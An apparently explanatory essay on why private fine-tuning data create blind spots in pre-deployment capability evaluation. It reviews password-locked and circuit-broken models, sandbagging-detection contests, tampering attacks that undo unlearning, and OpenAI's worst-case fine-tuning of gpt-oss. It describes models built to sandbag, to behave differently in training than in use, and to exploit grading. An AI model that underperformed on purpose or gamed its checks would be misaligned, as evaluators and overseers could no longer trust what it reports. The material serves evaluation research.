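# Private fine-tuning data and the blind spots of pre-deployment capability evaluation

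## What a capability evaluation claims and what fine-tuning changes

Before a developer releases an AI model, its staff and sometimes outside testers run capability evaluations, which measure what the model can do rather than what it tends to do or refuses to do. These evaluations include fields where skill could be dangerous, such as biology and cyberattacks. After release, other people often fine-tune the model, meaning they train it further on a smaller set of data or tasks of their own choosing. Much of that data is private, such as company records, user sessions, laboratory results and classified files, and the testers never had it. Can anyone predict from tests of the released model what it will do after others have trained it on such data?

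*DP-SelFT* (Sha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an ordinary situation. Law or contract may forbid an organisation to send its records to an outside service, and the newest hosted models often do not allow users to fine-tune them anyway. So the organisation takes an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, and fine-tunes it on its own machines, even where a commercial model would have been stronger. The model's developer sees neither the data nor the fine-tuned model.

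### Training before and after release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides training into two main stages. In pretraining, the developer trains the model on billions or trillions of examples, using tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months. Language models mostly learn to predict the next word at this stage. In post-training, the developer refines the resulting base model for use.

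Post-training takes several forms. In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer supplies example inputs with the answers the model should give, and adjusts the model towards those answers. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, people or an automatic checker score them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Continued pretraining continues next-word prediction on a chosen body of raw text, such as a set of manuals. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (2026) compares continued pretraining and supervised fine-tuning with retrieval, in which software looks up relevant documents and adds them to the model's input at the time of use, without changing the model itself.

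According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger models and more pretraining. This complicates testing before release, because post-training is the stage that outsiders can repeat, though seldom on a developer's scale.

It has also become cheap. A model's parameters sit in large grids of numbers, or weight matrices. Low-rank adaptation, usually shortened to LoRA, leaves each matrix $W$ as it is and adds a small correction:

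$$W' = W + \gamma BA$$

Here $\gamma$ is a constant, and $B$ and $A$ are two thin matrices, the only part that training changes. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a correction of rank 1, the lowest possible, needs 8,192. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, compared such adapters with full fine-tuning on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. The adapters did equally well on small and medium supervised datasets but fell behind once the data exceeded the adapter's capacity. In reinforcement learning, even rank 1 matched full fine-tuning, and the survey *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) cites an earlier experiment on LLaMA-7B with much the same outcome.

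Thinking Machines explains the reinforcement-learning result by how little information the model gets from each scored attempt: roughly one bit, little more than "good" or "bad". Ten thousand mathematics problems with 32 attempts each therefore yield about 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-parameter Llama has 3 million parameters to store them in. Supervised training provides something like a thousand times more information per token (a word or piece of a word). Reinforcement learning can therefore raise a score a great deal, but it conveys few facts, so an organisation that wants a model to learn the contents of its documents will train it on the text.

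### "Cannot" is a claim about an upper bound

Josh Clymer's 2025 essay for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, defines a capability evaluation as a procedure that yields an upper bound on the score a model will achieve on some measure of risk in a particular deployment. The developer picks the measure, builds a test task that resembles a dangerous one, pushes the model to do as well as it can, and extrapolates from the result. Pushing the model in this way, whether by prompting, tools or fine-tuning, is called elicitation.

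Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, call the same kind of number a lower bound. The two descriptions are compatible. A score of 40% proves that the model can reach 40%, but the claim that nobody will get more out of it needs a separate argument about who might try and with what resources. Riegler and colleagues want developers to publish the score as a lower bound, together with the prompts, surrounding software and fine-tuning budget behind it. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues more bluntly that, unless those conditions are reported, a statement about a model's capability only describes a testing configuration.

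The argument can be put in symbols. Let $S(M, D, C)$ be the best test score that anyone could reach starting from model $M$ with data $D$ and computing power $C$. Testers who hold data $D_T$ and computing power $C_T$ report $S(M, D_T, C_T)$, or less if they miss the best method. The risk depends on the highest score within reach of any deployer, meaning anyone who puts the model to use. If deployer $i$ holds $D_i$ and $C_i$, the reported score bounds the risk only when

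$$S(M, D_T, C_T) \;\geq\; \max_i \, S(M, D_i, C_i)$$

and the testers did find the best method. A deployer can always leave data or chips unused, so $S$ never falls when either grows. It follows that the inequality holds whenever the testers have at least as much computing power as every deployer and their data include everything that every deployer has. Private data rule out the second condition by definition. What remains is a weaker premise, that the testers' data serve *as well as* the deployers' for this particular test. That may be true. It is hard to check against files nobody outside can read.

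Clymer judges whether a bound holds by comparing the evaluators' labour and skill with those of the people they stand in for. A hundred full-time contractors probably outnumber all the lone terrorists they represent, and each is probably more able. No team can stand in for the whole machine-learning research community, so Clymer would have developers repeat the evaluation as methods improve. This reasoning is sound for labour and skill, but it leaves out access to data such as a company's laboratory records, which contractors don't gain by being more skilled.

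Developers have not always been able to establish these bounds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how several developers released models with additional safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. Evaluations can also overstate capability. The same report describes an "evaluation gap" in which models do well on tests and worse on real work, so a high score does not necessarily mean that a model is dangerous. The concern here is the *elicitation gap*, the difference between a model's score in an evaluation and the score that later users can reach with the same model.

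### Where the extra points come from

Some of the gap comes from refusals. A released model declines many dangerous requests, and capability tests score refusals as failures. Fine-tuning can stop the model from refusing without teaching it anything about the subject. Developers can measure this part of the gap themselves by testing a helpful-only version, a copy trained not to refuse.

A model may also hold knowledge that it does not use well until someone trains it a little. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands of parameters, out of billions, recovered 95% of the gap. *Bits That Count* (2026) reaches a similar result by measuring information. In many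 cases, a single example unlocked a large part of a model's maximum performance, while teaching a comparable skill from scratch took orders of magnitude more.

The measure behind that comparison is excess description length, which Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, define formally. Feed the model $n$ training examples one at a time. Before each update, record its loss $\ell_i$, which is the number of bits by which the correct answer surprised it. Then subtract the average loss $L_{\text{test}}$ of the finished model on fresh examples, and add up the differences:

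$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left( \ell_i - L_{\text{test}} \right)$$

Suppose a model starts out 2 bits per answer worse than it will be after training. If this shortfall disappears after three examples, it adds up to about 6 bits, and the model probably already had the skill. If it shrinks evenly over 10,000 examples, it adds up to about 10,000 bits, and the model learned the skill from the data. Donoway and colleagues stress that a latent capability and an absent one may produce the same score before any training. The calculation requires the training data, so testers cannot do it for a private dataset they do not have.

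The remaining source of gain is knowledge or skill that the model lacks and the data supply. *KItCAT* (Pulivarthi, Bhushan and colleagues, 2026), a study from IBM, demonstrates this clearly because one of its datasets describes 24 fictional companies, and no prompt could have drawn those facts out of the model before training. Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, scored 6.8% on questions about the companies before training and 13.6% after ordinary continued pretraining on the documents. It reached 26.8% with the best method, which blanks out random words in the input on each pass so that the model never trains on exactly the same text twice. On an IBM storage systems manual, the model's score rose from 25.6% to 29.7% with ordinary training and to 43.5% with a variant that swaps in random words.

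The model did learn new facts, and changing the technique but not the documents doubled its score on the fictitious companies. This is another reason not to treat a single fine-tuning attempt as the best possible. But the model still got nearly three in four of those questions wrong. Teaching a small model from a few documents that state each fact once is hard, so having secret files is not enough to give a deployer an expert model.

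Private data matter most for this last source of gain, new knowledge. Testers can remove refusals without private data. They can usually draw out latent knowledge too, since a handful of examples is often enough and a competent team can write them or find public ones. But if new knowledge exists only in a deployer's archive, no substitute data will contain it. Private data that only repeat what is on the public web don't pose this problem. Data filtering, the removal of hazardous material before pretraining, is an attempt to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model so that it would have to be supplied later.

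### An invented example

In a hypothetical example with invented figures, a developer has set a threshold of 70% for its model on a test of some dangerous skill.

| Version of the model | Score | Added points | Main source of the gain | Position against the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 40% | – | – | 30 below |
| Without refusals | 55% | 15 | Removed refusals | 15 below |
| Tuned on public data | 62% | 7 | Better use of existing knowledge | 8 below |
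| Tuned on private data | 74% | 12 | New knowledge or skill | 4 above |

The last version scores 34 points higher than the released model. Refusals account for 15 of those points, better use of existing knowledge for 7 and the private data for 12. A developer who tests only the released model will get a score far below the line and might feel quite safe. Testing a helpful-only version also gives a score below the line. So does fine-tuning on the best public data, as OpenAI did before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models, although this cuts the elicitation gap from 34 points to 12.

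A safety margin would help. If the developer had treated any score above 60% as over the threshold, the 62% from the public-data test would have counted. But the margin is hard to choose. We know ten points is enough here only because the table shows how much the private data add, and a real developer wouldn't have that row.

The split is also cleaner than it would be in practice. The public data might teach the model some new facts as well as help it use facts it already knew, and the private data might contain good examples that draw out existing knowledge. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG* points out that supervised fine-tuning can teach facts and an answer format at the same time. If a deployer tuned the released model directly on private files, one run might both remove its refusals and add new knowledge, and nobody could then tell how many points of the score gain came from each.

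### A real case, from essay marking

Kumar, Wittawatolarn and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Change*, studied a harmless task, grading the critical thinking in 500 American school essays. Human annotators had scored every essay on six rubrics, each with five levels. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model, using low-rank adapters, which took six to eight hours on a single graphics processor. They then had it grade by rubrics it had not seen in training. Their main measure was macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives rare grades the same weight as common ones.

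Llama scored 0.222 before fine-tuning and 0.353 after fine-tuning on other essays and other rubrics. It reached 0.431 when the training set also included the test essays, with human grades under the other rubrics only. OpenAI's much newer GPT-5-mini, prompted but not tuned, scored 0.410, and GPT-5 scored 0.450. The tuned Llama and GPT-5-mini are comparable, since GPT-5-mini leads on plain accuracy, 0.492 to 0.470.

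A test of the 8-billion-parameter model as released would have placed it far below GPT-5-mini at grading essays, but an afternoon of training closed the gap. Much of the gain seems to come from better use of abilities the model already had. Kumar and colleagues found that the untuned model clustered its grades at a few common levels, and that after training it used the whole scale. The untuned model also gave only a grade, whereas the tuned version wrote a justification first, which may account for some of the improvement. Because the essays are public, a tester could have run the same training before release, which would have been impossible if the training data had been a school's confidential marking records.

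## Experiments with deliberately hidden capabilities

Kumar and colleagues raised Llama's score on the school essays from 0.222 to 0.431, but nobody can tell whether a better method would have reached 0.5. Testers see only the score that their own method reached, and usually have nothing to compare it with. In the laboratory, researchers can get round this by taking a model with a known skill and training it to hide the skill. Since they know how well the model can really do, they can grade an elicitation method by the share of the hidden score that it brings back:

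$$R = \frac{s_{\text{after}} - s_{\text{hidden}}}{s_{\text{full}} - s_{\text{hidden}}}$$

If a model scores 20% while hiding its skill and 50% otherwise, a method that raises its score to 44% has recovered 24 of the 30 missing points, so $R$ is 80%.

These experiments also address the more specific worry of *sandbagging*, in which a model does worse on a test than it could. A developer might train a model to fool auditors, as Volkswagen hid its cars' emissions, or a future model might underperform without anyone intending it. Few natural cases are known, so researchers build artificial ones.

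### The password-locked models of 2024

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) hid models' skills behind a password in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They say a model possesses a capability if some reasonable prompt makes it perform well. A reasonable prompt can ask the model to translate like a professional, but it can't include a French–English dictionary, because the prompt would then supply the skill. A capability is hidden from testers if they know of no prompt that brings it out.

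For the programming task, the researchers fine-tuned DeepSeek-7B-Coder, an open-weight model, on solutions by GPT-4 and collected its answers to a set of problems. They collected a second set of answers from the much smaller Pythia-1B, which they had first trained to imitate the stronger model, so that it would at least attempt the problems. Then they trained another copy of DeepSeek-7B-Coder on both sets. With $x$ for a problem and $p$ for the password, the training data were

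$$D_{\text{lock}} = \{(x,\; y_{\text{weak}})\} \,\cup\, \{(p + x + p,\; y_{\text{strong}})\}$$

The finished model writes good code only when the prompt includes the password. Greenblatt and colleagues built similar locks for 12,500 mathematics problems, for multiple-choice questions from the general-knowledge test MMLU, and for critiques, in which the model explains why code is wrong. They then tried to recover each skill without the password by training the model on problems they had not used to build the lock.

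Training on two demonstrations of good code written by GPT-4 recovered most of the hidden programming ability, as did training on 128 demonstrations and reinforcement learning with no demonstrations. Two programs are too few to teach a model to code, so the training must have restored an ability the model already had. On tasks with long answers, a single demonstration was often enough, and 512 did little better than 4. MMLU required a few hundred, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries little information and is easy to memorise.

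Prompting did far worse. On the mathematics task, Greenblatt and colleagues tried up to ten worked examples, two well-known jailbreaks and various guesses at the password, but only phrases very close to the real password helped.

Recovery also spread from one subject to another. Training on demonstrations from one branch of mathematics restored performance in the others just as well as training on all of them. When the researchers locked a single model on both programming and mathematics, demonstrations from one restored performance in the other, even when each had its own password. On MMLU, the spread varied by subject. Demonstrations from a subject that the lock training had left out were not very effective.

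### Where recovery failed

The success of reinforcement learning depended heavily on how bad the locked model's answers were. In the version called expert iteration, the model attempted 640 problems, a checker marked the answers, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on 64 of the best. They repeated this 50 times, for 32,000 attempts in total. The method worked for programming and critiques as long as the locked model got a fair number of answers right. A model that imitated Pythia-1B, which is very bad at mathematics, rarely produced a correct solution to reinforce, so recovery was poorer. When the locked model had learned to output random text, reinforcement learning recovered nothing.

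Greenblatt and colleagues also fine-tuned the locked models on answers from Llama-7B, a weaker model. The locked models then outperformed Llama-7B but often remained far below their own performance with the password, however many demonstrations they were given. Anthropic had evaluated Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, and Greenblatt and colleagues say their result weakens what one can conclude from such a test.

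On the critique task, even training on good demonstrations left a large gap between the model and the strong critic. The researchers had produced the strong critic by reinforcement learning, and GPT-4 had written the reference critiques, which were probably hard for the model to imitate. Training on the strong critic's answers closed the gap, but a real tester would not have those answers.

A lock added by fine-tuning may be shallow and easy to undo. To check this, Greenblatt and colleagues trained very small models (18 million parameters) to apply chains of simple functions, and locked some of them from the start of training. These took two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as models locked afterwards, but the number was still small. This is a toy task, though, and a skill hidden in a real model may be harder to elicit than one that researchers have just trained into it.

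### Harder locks

Hofstätter and colleagues extended this work in *The Elicitation Game* (2025) by using circuit-breaking as well as password-locking. Circuit-breaking trains a model to divert its internal activity away from the hidden skill. Prompting and fine-tuning could each recover hidden multiple-choice ability, but activation steering, which makes a fixed change to the model's internal activity, could not. Only fine-tuning recovered hidden programming ability, and the researchers recommended that evaluators use it.

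Part of that verdict has since fallen. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, compared the internal activity of locked models when they answered honestly and when they underperformed. The difference defines a direction $v$. Where steering adds a push along $v$, their method removes whatever value the activity $h$ has along $v$ and writes in the honest value $t^*$:

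$$h \;\mapsto\; h - (h^{\top} v)\,v + t^{*} v$$

In one small model, the value along this direction is −28 in the locked state and +68 in the unlocked state. Accuracy stays low until the edit raises the value to roughly +31, about 61% of the way, and then jumps. Setting the value to zero leaves it below that point and recovers only 26% of the hidden score. Adding to the value can easily leave it too low as well, which would explain the earlier failures.

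The method matched fine-tuning on eleven password-locked models of up to 32 billion parameters, recovering between 94% and 101% of the hidden multiple-choice score. On the models that Hofstätter and colleagues released, it recovered 99% and 94% for two versions of Mistral-7B but 44% for Gemma-2-9B. It also restored programming ability in three code-specialised models, though Le and colleagues made those locks themselves and do not know whether the method would work on a harder one. It failed on circuit-broken models, which divert the activity again after each edit.

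The comparison with fine-tuning isn't quite even, because Le and colleagues used the password to record the honest state of the password-locked models. A real auditor would need another way to observe the model at its best, whereas fine-tuning needs only correct answers.

Fine-tuning on correct answers has also worked against other kinds of resistance. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models that resisted elicitation by reinforcement learning, but fine-tuning on example answers quickly recovered the hidden ability.

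### Changing the weights to predict what prompts will find

Most testers still rely on prompts, and a prompt search can always miss the one prompt that reveals a hidden capability. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) proposes testing a model by changing its weights or internal activity, even if its future users will only be able to type prompts. The proposal follows a rule from structural engineering that a building should be tested under heavier loads than it will ever carry.

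Che and colleagues applied eight methods meant to remove hazardous biological knowledge to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They saved the model at eight stages of each method and added one public model, for a total of 65. They then attacked these models with five prompt-based methods and six kinds of tampering. The table shows accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, where guessing yields about 0.25, for the original model and for four of the methods at their best.

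| Model | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Representation rerouting (circuit-breaking) | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| Random Misdirection for Unlearning | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 |

A tester using only prompts would have passed the rerouted model, concluding that it had almost no knowledge of the subject. Fine-tuning on 128 or fewer examples undid most of the unlearning within 16 steps. For six of the eight unlearning methods, a single step raised accuracy by more than 25 points. Tamper Attack Resistance withstood fine-tuning best, but the resulting model could barely write fluently.

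The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute then tried its own prompt attack, whose details most of the team did not know, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models. Adding tampering results to prompt results also improved forecasts of the worst prompt attack, raising the correlation between forecast and outcome from 0.77 to 0.83.

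This is good evidence about what later users could extract *by prompting*, at least from one family of 8-billion-parameter models. It is much weaker evidence about users who fine-tune. The original model, in the table's first row, had lost nothing, and the best tampering attack raised its accuracy only from 0.70 to 0.71. The same kinds of attack restored some 40 points to the rerouted model. Small fine-tuning runs on a few biology texts were never likely to teach the original model more, but a large private archive might.

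### Catching a model that underperforms

If testers could tell which models were sandbagging, they could save their most resource-intensive elicitation for those models. The UK AI Security Institute tests frontier models for the government, and undetected sandbagging could lead it to a wrong safety assessment, according to its *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study by the institute with FAR.AI and Anthropic, one team prepared five models, two of which hid abilities, and a second team had to find those two.

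The second team spent 160 hours reading the models' answers, trying prompts and examining internal activity. It judged one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three harmless models, and the only model it recommended for deployment was one of the two sandbaggers. One of the harmless models was small and weak but looked larger than it was, and the investigators mistook its lack of ability for concealment.

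In a second round, the team could train the models, and it got two out of five right. Fine-tuning on one correct demonstration of the task fully restored both sandbaggers' performance, though the team ran out of time and the researchers established this for one of them only after the contest. But the same training raised one harmless model's score by 10 points on hard science questions and the trusted comparison model's score by 10 points on a reasoning test. Some of this gain may come from learning the answer format, which Donoway and colleagues show can raise scores early in training, separately from learning the skill. A jump after one example doesn't prove that a model was hiding anything. Taylor and colleagues therefore advise developers, for now, to prioritize training the underperformance away over proving that it was there.

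They also found limits to that advice. One of the sandbaggers hid its ability only on a set of cybersecurity challenges, and demonstrations from other tasks did not restore it, although they had worked in the 2024 experiments. Training the models not to refuse did not restore their hidden abilities either, so a helpful-only version would not have exposed them. Josh Clymer anticipated this in an essay for Redwood Research. Such general training removes underperformance only if the model also underperforms during the training, and a model that holds back on a few important tasks may never do so.

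In these experiments, "full" performance means the best that the researchers had seen so far, and the cybersecurity case also casts doubt on whether that was the model's limit. The password raised the model's score by 13 points, while training on a single demonstration raised it by about 35. Taylor and colleagues kept the best-scoring stage of each training run, which inflates the result but is unlikely to explain a 22-point difference. A single transcript is also too little to teach much about hacking, so the model probably had ability that even its password did not bring out.

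Detection methods that require fewer resources have mostly worked poorly. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) reported that adding random noise to a model's weights often improved the scores of sandbagging models, as if the noise had damaged whatever held them back. In Taylor and colleagues' tests, the best-case improvement averaged about 9% where models were sandbagging and 4% where they were performing well, a difference too small and irregular to rely on. Noise failed on all eleven of Le and colleagues' locked models. Detectors that read a model's internal activity did better in the contest than reading its answers, but *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites evidence that their performance varies from model to model and carries over poorly between types of deception.

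### Old skills and new data

In every one of these experiments, the model had the skill before anyone hid it. The results therefore don't show that a developer who fine-tunes a model on good demonstrations before release has found out the most it can do. Greenblatt and colleagues note that their own work tests whether a method reveals what prompting could have reached, and that later fine-tuning or tools can expand a model's abilities beyond that.

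Clymer's essay distinguishes between two limits a developer may want to establish, one on what a model might do in use if it held back during the test, and the other on what people might get out of the model by modifying it. Locked models are a good way to grade methods for dealing with a model that holds back, but they have no equivalent of a deployer who brings new information. A company's laboratory records are more like the French–English dictionary, which Greenblatt and colleagues ruled out because it would supply the skill.

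The hypothetical developer described earlier had a model that scored 62% after fine-tuning on public data and 74% after fine-tuning on private data. If the developer's elicitation method had recovered all of the hidden skill in every locked model ever built, the developer could be fairly sure that the model had little hidden skill above 62%. The method would still not reveal the 12 points gained by fine-tuning on private data instead.

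The experiments do support the narrower claim that a model probably lacks a skill if a strong method with good demonstrations fails to elicit it. *Bits That Count* found that teaching a skill takes far more information than eliciting one, so a developer can infer from a failed elicitation that a deployer would need a substantial body of relevant data to teach the skill. No test of the model will reveal whether any deployer has such data.

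Even this narrower claim needs good demonstrations. Suppose the testers' best examples are right 30% of the time and the fine-tuned model levels off at 38%. Its real ability might be 40% or 80%, and a thousand more examples of the same quality wouldn't show which. Greenblatt and colleagues could tell that training on Llama-7B's answers had fallen short only because they had the password. Human experts aren't always good enough demonstrators either. Clymer notes that AI agents on one set of research tasks checked their score about eight times as often as people did, so a model that learned to copy the people might do worse than one left to find its own way of working.

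Reinforcement learning may close much of this gap. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* used weaker models to supervise a stronger one that had learned to sandbag on mathematics, science and competitive programming. When the supervisor was only moderately weaker, fine-tuning on its demonstrations recovered nearly all of the stronger model's performance. When it was much weaker, the demonstrations recovered less, but they disrupted the sandbagging enough for reinforcement learning to recover the rest. Reinforcement learning alone almost always taught the model to exploit flaws in the grading. The combined method also failed if the model could distinguish training from real use, because it could perform well in training and still sandbag afterwards. The tasks were short and single-step, as The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models* notes,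 and long projects would give a model many more opportunities to hide mistakes.

Private data can therefore matter even when they contain no new facts. A drug company's records of successful experiments may be better demonstrations than an outsider could write, and a handful of them might bring out an ability that thousands of mediocre examples did not. Testers can guard against this in ordinary programming, where good examples are plentiful, but it is much harder in fields where the best practitioners keep their work private. In those fields, testers are likely to have worse demonstrations than the deployer, and may report a score that is too low by an amount they cannot measure.

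## OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning of gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, a language model with 117 billion parameters, and of a smaller version. Anyone may download and modify the weights, and OpenAI cannot take them back. Before the release, OpenAI researchers tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could, using a method that Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call *malicious fine-tuning* in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. The developer trains its own model to be as skilled as possible in a hazardous field, then uses the model's test score to estimate the worst that an outsider could achieve.

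Developers of earlier open models mostly reported how often a model refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues object that such figures describe only the released version, which a determined attacker will change. Experiments with password-locked models tested whether evaluators can recover a skill the model already has. OpenAI tested how far someone else could raise the model's capabilities after release, which is closer to the problem that private data pose.

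OpenAI measured the results against the "High" level of its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for tracking dangerous abilities. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could manage without it. The framework also covers cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI did no special fine-tuning for self-improvement, because the model was far from High in that category and its training had already included many software and research tasks.

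### The assumed adversary

Wallace and colleagues imagine an adversary who understands machine learning, has good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, can collect training data in a hazardous field, and has a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This adversary cannot train a model like gpt-oss from scratch but can fine-tune a finished one extensively.

OpenAI's staff played the adversary, using the training system behind the company's reasoning models. Few attackers could match them, so the test does well on labour and skill, the two criteria by which Josh Clymer would judge it. The assumption that the adversary has a seven-figure budget is stranger. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) puts the model's training run at 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, or about $4 million at an assumed price of two dollars an hour, which is also a seven-figure sum. If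 so, the main obstacle to this adversary building their own model is expertise, along with the cost of the experiments needed before a successful run.

The High threshold in biology concerns novices, though, and no novice fits this description. The threshold and the description are compatible if a skilled group fine-tunes the model once and gives copies to people who could not have done it themselves. Wallace and colleagues also note that a novice probably could not have assembled some of their datasets, so the results should overstate what a novice could do alone.

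### Removing the refusals

The researchers began by rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, while scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of hard science questions, held up. This gave them a helpful-only version to compare with the models they trained further.

The released model scored zero on a test of long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, because it refused to answer them. Human experts score about 20%. Once the model no longer refused and had been trained for biology, it scored higher than the experts. A tester who evaluated only the released version would have recorded no ability on that test.

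### The biology run

For the biology run, the researchers gave the model a web browser and used reinforcement learning to train it to browse while reasoning. They combined public biology question sets with in-house ones, some made with the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific, and added browsing tasks from OpenAI's Deep Research agent. In early trials, the model had trailed human experts most at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The researchers therefore used o3, a stronger OpenAI model whose weights are not public, to plant errors in procedures from the internet, and trained gpt-oss to spot them.

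Wallace and colleagues then ran four main tests. One, the tacit-knowledge test, covers things that people usually learn by working in a field. Another, ProtocolQA, has questions about what went wrong in a published procedure. A third, TroubleshootingBench, has similar questions about 52 procedures that scientists had used in their own laboratories and that are not available online. An 80th-percentile baseline is a score that about four in five experts do not beat.

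| Test | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against experts | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long questions on biological threats | about 20% | above | below |
| Tacit knowledge | 63% (80th percentile); 80% (experts' most common answers) | between the two | one point above |
| ProtocolQA | 42% (median); 54% | below both | below |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% (80th percentile) | below | below |

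The two documents differ on some details. Wallace and colleagues describe the 54% on ProtocolQA as an 80th-percentile score, while OpenAI's model card lists it as a consensus baseline. In the card, o3 also ranks first on tacit knowledge. The card's figures come from the release version, whereas the study used a nearly finished one, and a one-point lead could easily reverse between the two versions.

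SecureBio, a non-profit that studies risks from biotechnology, contributed four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, with browsing. According to the model card, in its wider assessment SecureBio still rated the fine-tuned model below o3 in reliability and depth.

The fine-tuned gpt-oss had only a small lead over other open models on most of the tests. It roughly tied with Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, on tacit knowledge and scored slightly higher than DeepSeek R1 on ProtocolQA. On the long questions, random variation could explain its differences from both models and from Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking. On TroubleshootingBench, however, gpt-oss outscored all three by a statistically significant margin, even before the biology training.

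Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing the model's refusals and giving it a browser. They also tried sampling many answers to each question and taking the most common one, but this did not help. The specialised biology data may have helped, but the model still fell short of the experts on laboratory procedures, the weakness the data were meant to fix.

### The cybersecurity run

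The cybersecurity run used capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a prepared system to find a hidden string of text. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 challenges that were high-school level, college level or uncategorised, and kept the professional-level ones for the final test. The model could use a command line with standard security tools, and a browser that blocked sites with published solutions.

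Its score on the professional challenges rose slightly, but by no more than chance could explain. Based on the figures in OpenAI's model card, it scored three points below o3. The researchers also tested the models on five cyber ranges, four easy and one of medium difficulty. These are simulated networks in which an attacker must chain several steps together. Without hints, every model scored 0%, including o3. The study implies that some models succeeded with hints, whereas the model card states that none did.

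Each of these scores already allows for repeated attempts, because a challenge counts as solved if the model succeeds at least once in twelve tries. To estimate what greater persistence might achieve, Wallace and colleagues fitted this curve:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^{k^{\alpha}}$$

Here $k$ is the number of attempts and $p$ is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The exponent $\alpha$ is 1 if the attempts are independent and lower if they tend to fail for the same reasons. With a hypothetical $p$ of 10%, twelve attempts would succeed at least once 72% of the time if they were independent, but 31% of the time if $\alpha$ were 0.5.

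The fitted curve suggests that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. Someone searching open-source code for flaws on their own machines might well be able to make that many attempts, but someone attacking a live system would probably be caught long before reaching that number.

Training on 264 puzzles made little difference because the model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and OpenAI had already trained it extensively in this sort of work. Even after training with the browser, the model did not try to browse 74% of the time, and browsing turned up something helpful only 4% of the time. Most failures had little to do with security knowledge. The model wasted time on slow commands, mishandled its tools, failed to use hints or abandoned promising approaches.

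The researchers also fine-tuned the model on successful solutions by a precursor of o3, and had it propose several next steps and choose the best. No method added more than four points. Because demonstrations had worked so well on locked models, their failure here suggests that gpt-oss had little unused hacking skill, at least of the kind these challenges measure.

### What the fine-tuning left out

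OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, reviewed the experiments and concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached High in either field, even after this training. That is a much stronger basis for release than a test of the model without it. But the conclusion applies only to the data OpenAI had, and Wallace and colleagues concede that their training sets were fairly small and did not cover all the necessary skills. The cybersecurity set included many cryptography puzzles but no real "zero-days", flaws that a software's maker does not yet know about. A security company, by contrast, may have years of its own reports on flaws in real systems.

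The training method matters as much as the amount of data. OpenAI relied mainly on reinforcement learning, which teaches a model few facts. An organisation that wanted a model to absorb its archive would more likely continue pretraining on the text. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that many harmful abilities depend more on knowledge than on reasoning, and that further pretraining might add more than their method did.

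One obvious candidate for that further pretraining was the hazardous biological material that OpenAI had filtered out before training gpt-oss, but the researchers never added it back. They did compare gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model with similar general ability. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets roughly in half for gpt-oss but not for o4-mini, yet the two did about equally well in biology after the same anti-refusal training. Wallace and colleagues suggest that an attacker might therefore gain little in the short term by training gpt-oss on more biology text.

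This is reassuring only about halving the data. Half of a large collection may still contain most of its important facts, because textbooks and papers repeat one another. But documents that a filter removes could contain facts that appear nowhere else, and so could a laboratory's unpublished notes.

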